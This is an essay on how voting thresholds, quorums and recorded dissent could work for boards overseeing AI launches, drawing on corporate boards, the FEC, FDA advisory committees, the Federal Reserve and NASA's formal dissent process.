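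Stockholders can deadlock too. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a family company whose stockholders could not agree on new directors in 1998, so the nine existing directors stayed on. The five outsiders left the next year, leaving four siblings on the board. When two of them refused to attend the next stockholders' meeting, the other two asked a court to appoint a custodian.

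A custodian is a poor remedy for a deadlock over safety. The test is whether the business faces irreparable injury, so a stockholder could cite profits lost while a model's release is delayed. Danger to the public would count only if it also threatened the company. The custodian's task is to continue the business, with no special weight given to caution. A lawsuit is also slow compared with a launch schedule, and the procedure doesn't apply to outside advisory boards.

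In a close corporation, which has few stockholders, a Delaware court can appoint a provisional director instead of a custodian, which is a milder remedy (FindLaw, *Appointment of custodian for close corporation*). An AI company could arrange something similar privately by choosing in advance a neutral expert who would join the board only to settle a tie. This would work for an even split but not for the kind of deadlock that Donaldson and colleagues modeled, in which directors block an improvement because they hope for a better one later.

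### Why directors record their dissent

In some states, a director who stays silent through a vote is legally treated as agreeing to the result. Washington's statute, published by the Washington State Legislature, applies this rule to any director present when the board approves an action, unless she objects to the meeting at the start, has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives the company written notice of it. Counsel Stack's *Dissent to or Abstention from Action* reproduces a similar rule from Texas. Washington's rule follows the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that 33 jurisdictions had adopted fully or almost fully by 2020, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020).

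Other states limit the presumption to certain unlawful acts. In New York, these include improper loans to directors and improper purchases of the company's own shares, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. In Delaware, directors can be personally liable for unlawful dividends and share purchases. According to the text on FindLaw, a director who dissented or was absent can escape that liability by having her dissent entered in the minutes at the time or as soon as she learns of the decision.

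These rules give directors a personal reason to speak up, but a one-line dissent in the minutes, without reasons, is enough to protect them. The incentive is also weak for most safety decisions. Liability for unlawful dividends does not cover a product launch, and a Delaware charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness as long as they act loyally and in good faith.

Few people can read the minutes. Under the Delaware Code, a stockholder can inspect them for a proper purpose connected with owning the stock, but the company may impose confidentiality and black out unrelated passages. The provision does not give this right to regulators, employees or the public. An AI board could still copy the useful part of the Washington rule by stating that silence counts as approval. Members with doubts would then have to record them, and the board could also ask for a paragraph of reasons.

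### How often directors disagree

Board minutes are usually private, so researchers have rarely been able to study how directors vote. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses a year of complete minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009.

On average across the companies, 3.3 percent of decisions were not unanimous. Boards wholly or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal 2.5 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time on business matters. In 99 percent of cases, management presented a single option.

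When nearly every vote is unanimous, a two-thirds rule and a simple majority almost always give the same result. The threshold could still matter, because executives may hold back proposals they expect to lose, and the minutes would not record them.

The directors were more active before the vote. In 63 percent of meetings, they at least once asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that both wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One told its chief executive to write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said he would see the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget unchanged, so their objections don't show in the vote.

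At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI company could handle a launch the same way, by presenting it as an update. A voting threshold has no effect if the board never votes, so the rules need to list which decisions require a vote.

Unlike the boards of most AI companies, these boards had directors appointed by government ministers, and the chief executive could not be one of them. The minutes left out private conversations. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that earlier interviews at large American companies showed directors avoiding confrontation with the chief executive. An AI safety board might disagree more often if the company chose its members for their different views of the risks. Even then, a lack of recorded dissent would be weak evidence that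 the members have no doubts.

### What dissent does to companies and careers

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose the votes of their independent directors (those with no significant business ties to the company), including who dissented and why. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected every case from 2004 to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings, and they estimate that those meetings were about 0.6 percent of all board meetings. Only 5.9 percent of independent directors ever dissented. In 597 of the 859 cases, the dissenter was alone.

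Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, largely because independent directors were outnumbered. The median board had nine members, three of them independent, and passed proposals by majority vote. The other six could pass a proposal even if all three independent directors objected, and could still have done so under a two-thirds rule, which requires six votes. The three could have blocked a proposal only if it needed at least seven votes. An AI company that appoints three independent safety experts to a nine-member board therefore gives them no veto under the usual thresholds.

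The dissents did affect the companies in other ways. In the week of a dissent, media coverage rose to more than four times its normal level, and the share price fell 2.6 percent on average around the event. Banks became less willing to lend, and regulators took more enforcement action. Jiang and colleagues conclude that dissent improves governance mainly by informing people outside the boardroom. If they are right, an outvoted member of an AI board can have similar influence only when outsiders learn of her objection, so a confidential note in the minutes would not be enough.

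Publicity may also discourage dissent, since a director who knows her vote could lower the share price has a reason to keep quiet. The Chinese data can't show how large this effect is, because there are no comparable records from before 2004.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results. Younger directors and those with stronger reputations dissented more. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms, and those in their first term dissented less than those in their second, probably because they still hoped for reappointment. An AI company could remove that pressure by appointing safety members for a single term. But the term should not be too long, because in Donaldson and colleagues' model, long terms make deadlock worse.

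The evidence on what happens to dissenters is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats on other companies' boards than fellow directors who had not dissented, and faced a lower risk of punishment if regulators found wrongdoing. Ma and Khanna studied a different kind of disclosure, the joint opinions that a company's independent directors had to issue on major events. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of that work, concern for reputation led directors to disagree openly even though it made them more likely to lose their current seats.

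*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that investors seemed to value vigilant directors, but that those directors tended to lose board seats and received no reward in the long run. The study suggests that Chinese companies may prefer lenient directors, whom managers can control more easily. The findings conflict on the long-term reward, but two of these studies link dissent to a loss of board seats. A member of an AI board has little prospect of a reward elsewhere, because so few such boards exist.

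Fear of punishment can also make directors more willing to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a more recent study of Chinese boards, found that independent directors voted against management more often after regulators penalized a fellow member of another board for negligence. The effect was long-lasting, and the working paper by Ding and coauthors reports that it was stronger when the two directors shared a professional background or gender, and when the observing director's own company was at greater risk of a penalty. Outside advisers to an AI company usually face no such penalty for approving a dangerous model, so they lack this reason to object.

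### Whom directors answer to

Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. At an ordinary company, a director who wants to delay a profitable launch must believe that the delay is good for the business, perhaps because it avoids lawsuits. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's operating company, can weigh profit against a stated public purpose. An outside adviser can object solely because a model might hurt people.

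The Chinese results apply only partly to AI launches. The largest group of disputed proposals concerned investments, mergers and restructuring, and another large group concerned deals with people or firms connected to the company. Stockholders would have borne most of the losses from a bad decision, so they had good reason to sell when a director objected. A dangerous AI model might harm the public while earning money for investors. If a director dissented, those investors might demand a new director rather than a safer model.

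Stockholders could often replace a blocking minority of directors before the next vote. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms typically take board seats in the startups they fund and often hold most of the voting power.

A company can make its safety directors harder to remove by staggering the directors' terms, because stockholders can then usually remove a director only for cause. It can also create a separate class of stock whose holders elect the safety directors and are the only stockholders who can remove them without cause. The safety directors would then depend on those holders for their seats, so the company would need to place the stock with someone who doesn't profit from its AI launches.

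## How thresholds and quorums have worked in expert and regulatory bodies

Public bodies follow voting rules set by law or regulation, and they leave better records than company boards. The politicians who appoint their members can still disable them, much as stockholders can often replace a company's directors. Some public bodies must approve a project before it starts, which resembles an approval vote on a launch. Others must vote before acting against someone who breaks the rules, which is closer to a halt vote.

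### Ethics committees for research on people

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a majority of the committee's members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. A study then needs approval from a majority of those present.

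The requirement for a nonscientist is a quorum of composition, which specifies who must attend as well as how many. It prevents medical researchers from approving a colleague's experiment without at least explaining it to someone outside their profession. The nonscientist has only one vote, so the scientists can still outvote her. An AI board could similarly require the presence of at least one member whom the company doesn't employ.

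If only one member of the committee counts as a nonscientist, she can stop every meeting by staying away, and illness would have the same effect. A committee can avoid this by appointing at least two such members or naming alternates.

Under the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee may consult outside experts, but they may not vote with it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that such experts could have a temporary vote, which carries a risk of capture that the federal rule avoids.

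The regulations also let university or hospital officials stop a study that the committee has approved, but don't let them approve one that it hasn't. An AI company could copy this by letting its executives cancel a launch that the board has approved, but not proceed with one that it has rejected.

A single experienced reviewer can approve some low-risk studies, which speeds up routine work, but only the full committee can reject one, so no one person can block a study. This also gives researchers a reason to describe their studies as low-risk. A quorum rule determines who decides but not what standard they apply, so two committees that follow the same rule can reach opposite decisions about the same study. For that reason, a company shouldn't be able to choose which of several boards reviews its model.

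### Votes that only advise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs and medical devices. Their votes don't bind the agency, so there is no threshold for passing a motion. The FDA sees the tally, hears the members' reasons and makes its own decision.

FDA committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2008 guidance, the agency recommended that they vote simultaneously so that early votes would not influence later ones.

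Voting in sequence can lead to herding, in which members follow earlier votes instead of their own evidence. Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and each of nine members has independent evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two vote yes, a third member whose own evidence points to no has two reasons to vote yes and one to vote no, so she votes yes. The fourth member learns nothing from her vote and faces the same choice, as does every later member. If members reason this way, and follow their own evidence when the earlier votes are evenly split, the majority is wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent if they vote simultaneously.

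Herding also makes a committee look more certain than it is, since a 9–0 vote may rest on the evidence of two people. This matters because the FDA seems to give more weight to united votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The agency went against the committee 22 percent of the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Ross told MedCity News, in *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), that only a lack of consensus predicted a departure, not media attention or members' conflicts of interest.

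When a committee made a favorable recommendation, the FDA reached a more restrictive decision 23 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that, where the two disagreed, the agency tended to be less likely than its committees to make new safety changes. In both situations, the FDA leaned toward leaving things as they were rather than consistently toward caution. The evidence on safety changes is thin, though, because 349 of the 376 meetings concerned the approval of a product or of a new use for one, leaving only 27 about anything else (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*).

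An AI company would probably depart from its advisers in the opposite direction from the FDA, because the company loses money when it delays a model, whereas the FDA earns no profit from the drugs it approves. If executives also take united votes more seriously, members who want to stop a launch have a reason to hide their disagreements. Simultaneous voting prevents members from following one another by accident, but it can't stop them from agreeing beforehand to vote the same way.

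The FDA also decides when to ask for a vote. Brennan reports that only 404 of its 759 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 included a voting question. Craven (2023) reports in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* that the number of meetings then declined. An advisory board that votes only on request can therefore lose influence without any change to its rules.

### Four votes out of six

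The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law under a supermajority rule meant to prevent capture by a political party. It has six seats, no more than three members may belong to one party, and most important actions need four votes (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). When each party holds three seats, neither can investigate its opponents without a vote from the other.

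Because the threshold is a fixed number, vacancies make it stricter:

| Commissioners in office | Share who must agree | Commissioners needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Two thirds | 3 |
| 5 | Four fifths | 2 |
| 4 | All | 1 |
| 3 or fewer | No motion can pass | – |

The appeals court opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* describes a complaint that came before the commission when it had only four members. Two voted against enforcement, although one vote against would have been enough to block it.

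Deadlocks at the Federal Election Commission became more common in the decade after 2006. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Election Commission* (2015), found that commissioners deadlocked on about 13 percent of the enforcement cases closed in 2008 and 2009, and on 24.4 percent of those closed in 2014. Ravel (2017), in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, counted individual votes and found that the share of substantive votes ending in deadlock rose from 2.9 percent in cases closed in 2006 to about 30 percent in cases closed in 2016.

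Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, blamed the three Republicans for voting as a bloc. The Republicans disputed her account, calculating that 78 percent of the commission's votes in 2016 were unanimous. Ravel replied that their count included routine business such as approving minutes and setting staff salaries. Both sets of figures can be correct. An AI board could likewise agree on nearly everything and still deadlock on the launches that matter most, so its overall rate of agreement would be a poor measure of how well it handles them.

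The threshold was four votes throughout this period, so it can't by itself explain why deadlocks became ten times as common. A supermajority rule may work for years while members are willing to compromise, then fail when one group stops compromising. A company won't discover this weakness if it tests its voting rule only with a cooperative board.

Some people think the FEC's deadlocks show that its voting rule works. "Congress set this place up to gridlock," one Republican commissioner told the New York Times. Supporters argue that enforcement is more legitimate when both parties must agree to it. A bill introduced in Congress in 2015 would have made ties less likely by cutting the commission to five members. But a party with three of the five seats might then have been able to punish its opponents alone.

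The case for such a rule is weaker for an AI board. The FEC's rule protects people from unjust punishment, because nothing happens to the accused when the commission deadlocks. If an AI board needed four of its six members to halt a launch, a deadlock would let the launch go ahead, so three allies of the company's executives could prevent any halt. A delayed launch loses the company money, but that harm isn't comparable to unjust punishment.

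Repeated votes make action harder still. An FEC case can require four votes at each of four stages: opening an investigation, finding probable cause, approving a settlement and filing a lawsuit. If a motion had a 90 percent chance of passing at each stage, a case would get through all four only 66 percent of the time. Requiring a series of votes adds caution when the votes are to approve something, as at the checkpoints Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, but when they are to halt something, it would give the company several chances to avoid the halt.

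### Splits that leave a case open

A deadlocked board may not even be able to close a case. In April 2021 the FEC split three to three on whether to pursue a complaint against Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group. It then split the same way on whether to close the file.

Some FEC commissioners used deadlock as a tactic to let complainants try to enforce the law. Three commissioners can't pass a motion to enforce it, but they can block a motion to close the complaint. While the complaint stays open, the person who made it can sue the FEC for failing to act. The same three commissioners can then stop the FEC from defending itself in court, which takes four votes. If the FEC loses and still does nothing, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

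In *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, Moore (2025), who helped develop this strategy, calls it "Project Ripcord", after the cord that opens a reserve parachute. The Institute for Free Speech (2021) described it in a court brief as a scheme to hand the FEC's powers to private parties. CREW (2026), a watchdog group that has brought such cases, defended it as a legitimate response to commissioners who were working against enforcement.

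Whoever is right, the dispute arose because a tie had no agreed meaning. An AI board's rules should state what happens after a tie on each kind of motion, including a motion to end a review. Otherwise, executives could treat a deadlocked review as finished while the worried members treat it as still open.

The courts have partly filled another gap in the FEC's rules by requiring commissioners who vote against enforcement in a deadlock to file a statement of reasons. Courts treat that statement as the commission's own explanation, according to a 2024 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Otherwise, a blocking minority could defeat a case without explaining itself. An AI board could likewise require members who block a halt to file their reasons.

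### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC has lost its quorum four times:

| Lost | Restored | What left it short of members |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Mid-2008 | Temporary appointments expired |
| End of August 2019 | June 2020 | A resignation, after two earlier ones |
| July 2020 | December 2020 | Another resignation |
| End of April 2025 | Senate vote due on December 7, 2026 | Two resignations and a dismissal |

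In the latest case, the FEC lost its quorum after three departures in 2025. One commissioner resigned on January 20 to work for the vice president. President Trump dismissed a second, Ellen Weintraub, effective January 31, though she disputed his power to do so. A third resigned at the end of April. If Weintraub had stayed, the FEC would have kept its quorum until another member left in October.

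In 2007 the FEC prepared for a shortage of members by adopting a rule that lets fewer than four commissioners handle 20 kinds of basic business, such as approving contracts and filling senior posts temporarily. To prevent one party from taking control, the rule treats a motion as rejected if all the votes for it come from members of the same party. After October 2025, the only two commissioners left were Democrats. They could not approve even this basic business, as the FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) explains, so the partial shutdown became nearly complete.

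An AI board could make the same mistake. If every halt needed support from both company-appointed and independent members, the company could prevent halts by leaving all the independent seats empty. A rule that requires a particular kind of member needs a fallback for when those seats are empty.

The commission's backlog reached 350 cases while it could not vote during the 2019–2020 shutdown, according to AllSides' *Federal Election Commission Regains Powers with New Member* (2020). NOTUS's *FEC Commissioners Begin a De Facto Shutdown with a Warning for Congress* reported that the commissioners had largely cleared the backlog by the time the next shutdown began.

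Counts of the new backlog differ. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cited the FEC's chair as saying that 307 enforcement matters were stalled, up from 154 a year earlier. But NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* quoted the chair as counting 195 pending matters, so the figures may cover different categories. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the backlog had passed 300 by December 2026 and that about a third of the matters were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. If the deadline passes, the accused escape a penalty without anyone voting in their favor.

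In April 2026, the Federal Election Commission (2026) told a court that it had no authority to argue the merits of a lawsuit against it because it lacked a quorum.

President Trump announced two nominees in February 2026, more than nine months after the FEC lost its quorum. A Senate committee approved them on December 1 in a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, and confirmation looked likely. The chair had written, "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four" (Broussard, 2026, *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*).

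With exactly four commissioners, two from each party, every action would need a unanimous vote. Any one of them could block a new investigation, and one resignation would shut the commission down again. A board that sets its quorum equal to its voting threshold will face the same problem whenever it has just enough members to meet.

### Removing members to stop a board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines how US counterterrorism programs affect privacy, lost its quorum when members were removed. The board has five seats and needs three members to act. On January 21, 2025, two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days. They refused and lost their posts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already leaving,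 so only one member, a Republican, remained.

The Record reported that without a quorum, the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved. The timing mattered because Congress was due to decide in 2026 whether to renew a major surveillance law. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc discussed European concern about a data-transfer agreement with the United States that relied substantially on the board's independent reports. An AI board could similarly lose its quorum just before a launch decision it was meant to inform.

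LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a judge ruled their removals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. The D.C. Circuit suspended that order on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeals court later put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision on the president's power to fire members of another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

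That decision came in June 2026, when the court overturned a precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). According to Turley (2026), in *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*, the president removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, within two weeks of the ruling. The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board's members.

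The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. When it had only three members, the president could stop it from acting by firing just one of them, Gwynne Wilcox, as Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) describes.

The NLRB had already tried to get around its quorum once. In late 2007 it had four members, and the terms of two were about to end. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, relying on a law that lets two members act as a quorum of such a group. When the third member's term ended a few days later, the other two went on to decide almost 600 cases in the next 27 months.

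In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that two members of the National Labor Relations Board had no authority to decide cases on their own. In the majority's view, the group exercising the board's powers had to keep three members, even though two of them could form a quorum. The ruling opened the two members' decisions to challenge, and the board had to reconsider many of them. Like the sole director in *Applied Energetics*, the two members had acted for years before a court stopped them.

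The dissent's argument in *New Process Steel* deserves some weight, because the alternative was to leave hundreds of disputes unresolved. The two members came from different parties and decided only the cases on which they agreed, so this was hardly a case of one party capturing the board. But the same arrangement would let a faction hand a board's powers to a small group and then wait for the other members to leave. If an AI board delegates its powers to a subcommittee, the delegation should end when the subcommittee falls below a stated size.

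### Who gains from an empty seat

The effect of losing a quorum depends on what happens when the body can't act. A research ethics committee without a quorum can't approve new studies at a meeting, so the university that appoints its members has a strong reason to fill the seats. At the Federal Election Commission, the people under investigation benefit from vacancies, and the politicians who fill the seats run campaigns that the commission regulates. An AI company that appoints its own board would have the same reason as the university to fill seats if launches needed the board's approval. If the board could only halt launches, the company could disable it by leaving vacancies unfilled.

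An approval rule forces the company to appoint board members, whom the public can then judge. With a halt board, the company can leave seats empty and blame the search for suitable candidates. An approval rule doesn't protect a board against capture, however, because the company may quickly fill the seats with people who will say yes.

FEC commissioners can stay in office after their terms expire until successors take over, so an appointer can't empty a seat just by waiting. One of the two commissioners who remained in 2025 was serving on an expired term. The rule doesn't prevent resignations or dismissals, and the appointer can at any time replace a member whose term has expired. An AI company could add a deadline after which someone else, such as the remaining independent members, fills the vacancy.

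These public bodies have legal force that most AI boards lack. While the FEC lacked a quorum, campaign finance law still applied, the Justice Department could prosecute crimes, and a restored commission could later take up cases still within the statute of limitations. If an AI company launches a model while its board lacks a quorum, a later vote may come too late to prevent harm. Companies could also release many generations of models during a 19-month delay.

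Vacancies are easier to see and challenge on a public body than on a company's board. Reporters and campaign groups counted the FEC's stalled cases, and the privacy board's former members could challenge their removal in court. A company might not announce that an adviser has left, and the adviser may have no right to sue. But a company can fill a seat in days because it doesn't need a president and a divided Senate to agree on a replacement. A long vacancy on an AI board would therefore be harder to excuse than one at the FEC.

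## What dissents and minority reports have done in practice

A recorded dissent can inform people who can act on it, but members may not object at all if they expect to be identified. Central banks, NASA and the United Nations' climate panel have each handled this problem differently.

### Votes that foretold later decisions

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the UK's main interest rate by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) found that these votes help predict later changes in the rate, even after accounting for what investors already expected, as measured by market interest rates and futures prices. Investors also seemed to adjust their expectations in response to the votes.

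Suppose seven members vote to keep the rate at 4 percent and two vote to raise it to 4.25 percent. The average vote is 4.06 percent, slightly above the rate the committee chose, which is a hint that the next change will be a rise.

This is good evidence that published dissents inform outsiders, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions. The minority may have persuaded its colleagues, or everyone may have seen the same economic news, with the minority needing less of it to change course. A later rise also doesn't prove that the minority was right, since the rise could have been a mistake.

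The number of dissents is also a poor measure of how uncertain a decision is. Firrell and Reinold found in *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees* that committee members disagree about as much in very uncertain periods as in calmer ones. AI board members could therefore vote unanimously to launch a model despite a great deal of doubt, which is a reason to publish their risk estimates along with their votes.

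Unlike an AI board, an interest-rate committee also faces nearly the same question many times, so an outvoted member's warning can still influence the next decision. A warning about an AI model may help with the next model, but it comes too late for the current one if the company has already released the weights.

### When members learn that their words will become public

The Bank of England's votes show members' final positions. The US Federal Reserve unintentionally gave researchers a way to test what happens when the discussion itself becomes public.

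The Fed sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee, where 19 members discuss policy and 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new meetings.

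Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this surprise to test whether publicity makes members more reluctant to disagree. In their model, members care about their reputations as experts and decide whether to voice a dissent in private or in public. Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate, which gave 1,205 stated preferences. Members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan once they knew that the public would eventually read their words.

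The transcripts also contain much more disagreement than the formal votes, which were nearly always unanimous or close to it, so a lack of dissenting votes is hard to interpret. Lacker (2024), in *Governance and Diversity*, treats the scarcity of recent dissents at the Fed as strong evidence that its members' views have become less diverse. But the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes widespread disagreement in the committee's discussions and attributes its united front to the power of the chair, whose preference the final decision has historically followed very closely.

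Comparing meetings before and after 1993 can't fully separate the effect of publicity from other changes, such as a different economy or new members with more academic backgrounds. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addressed this by comparing members with each other. Newcomers have less established reputations, so publicity should affect them more than it affects veterans. The study followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993 for roughly four years before and after that date, and used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each person talked about.

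They examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave prepared views on the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The table shows how the policy debate changed. All figures are percentages of the average before the change, and the last column compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years of Fed experience.

| Policy debate | Average change after October 1993 | Additional change for newcomers |
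|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +29.9% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |

Members spoke at greater length but less often, and asked fewer questions. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might explain some of the average drop in statements. But the editing would not explain why newcomers changed so much more than veterans. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an invented date in 1990, they found almost no such differences.

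Newcomers also talked more like people who agreed with Greenspan, but this result is less secure. The effect was only 3.5 percent, and dissent was estimated statistically from the topics each person discussed. In Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Publicity also had a benefit. In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers cited 48 percent more numbers relative to veterans and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they did more homework. Colleagues, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up topics the newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss of candor. That may be right, but their measure of influence tracks which topics spread, not whether the committee set better interest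 rates. Members could also have cited more figures to look well prepared.

An AI board could try to encourage preparation without discouraging members from speaking by splitting its meetings into two parts, as the Fed does. Members would first write assessments of a model, knowing that the company would later publish them, and then question each other in a session with no verbatim record. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but it is plausible because the Fed's members changed in opposite ways in the two parts of their meetings.

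Members can also move a sensitive conversation out of a recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably don't explain the results, because the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors. But a small AI board could easily decide on a launch by telephone before the recorded debate, making the debate a formality.

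### NASA's formal dissent procedure

At a central bank, a dissent becomes public after the decision, while NASA's procedure is meant to bring the dissent to someone more senior who can still change the decision.

Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2023), staff assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the dissenter considers important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. The dissenter must explicitly request a Formal Dissent and give a sound rationale, because the rules exclude "vague or unyielding opposition".

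The two sides then write down together the facts they agree on, along with their own positions, reasons and recommendations, and present this jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to the level above, and eventually to the administrator, who runs the agency. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the people higher up. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, written for an earlier version of the procedure, notes that the joint preparation also makes the next decision more efficient. The senior manager doesn't have to spend the meeting working out what the disagreement is about.

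NASA has officials called Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health. They are funded separately from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't punish them by cutting their budget. They must formally agree before a project accepts a safety risk, and if the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it must agree as well. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) makes these officials responsible for guiding dissents through the dissent process.

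The chair of each of NASA's management councils makes the decision alone, and the other members advise rather than vote. Dissenters can't block the decision, however many there are, but any one of them can force a more senior person to take responsibility for it.

*Stifling Dissent*, a survey of US agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that investigate and resolve it. NASA's channel is of the second kind. POGO found few public examples of a dissent channel leading to a change or a serious reconsideration of policy. Some successes may have stayed private, but an AI company shouldn't assume that its dissent channel works just because it has one.

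### A shuttle launch over two objections

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the space shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. The launch-review rules at the time already let dissenters take their objections to the administrator.

In 2003, foam from a fuel tank damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth. By 2006 the main worry was the tank's 37 ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that covered brackets. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. NASA classified the hazard as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a disaster was probable if it flew the same design about 100 times, although it planned only about 17 more flights.

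The disagreement had been building for months. A redesigned ramp had shed a large chunk of foam in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little. The engineers were divided, and SpaceNews reported that the administrator, Michael Griffin, decided in April to fly with the old design. O'Connor and Scolese had already opposed using it, according to Spaceflight Now. A safety panel at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center also rejected the tank manufacturer's account of the risk and pressed for the more serious classification (Bergin, 2006, *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*).

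About 20 senior officials gave their verdicts at the final review in June, and only O'Connor and Scolese said "no go", according to Kestenbaum (2006) of NPR. Both then had to sign a certificate stating that they agreed with the launch. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they crossed out that statement and wrote by hand that they remained opposed because the shuttle might be lost. But they added that they would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the International Space Station for rescue.

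Griffin had to answer them. Normally, a dissent would have led to a second review at his level. But he attended the first one, heard the arguments and formally accepted the risk there, so the dissent didn't delay the launch. O'Connor said he had voted "no go" to make sure the decision was made at the highest level (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

Griffin disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" label and argued that foam damage would not stop the crew from reaching orbit. He also wanted to finish building the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010. He accepted that another major accident could end the shuttle program, but distinguished that risk from a risk to the crew.

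A weakness in this argument was that the rescue shuttle would have flown with the same foam ramps, so NASA might have had to launch it just after seeing those ramps cause serious damage. O'Connor acknowledged that this would have been a difficult decision.

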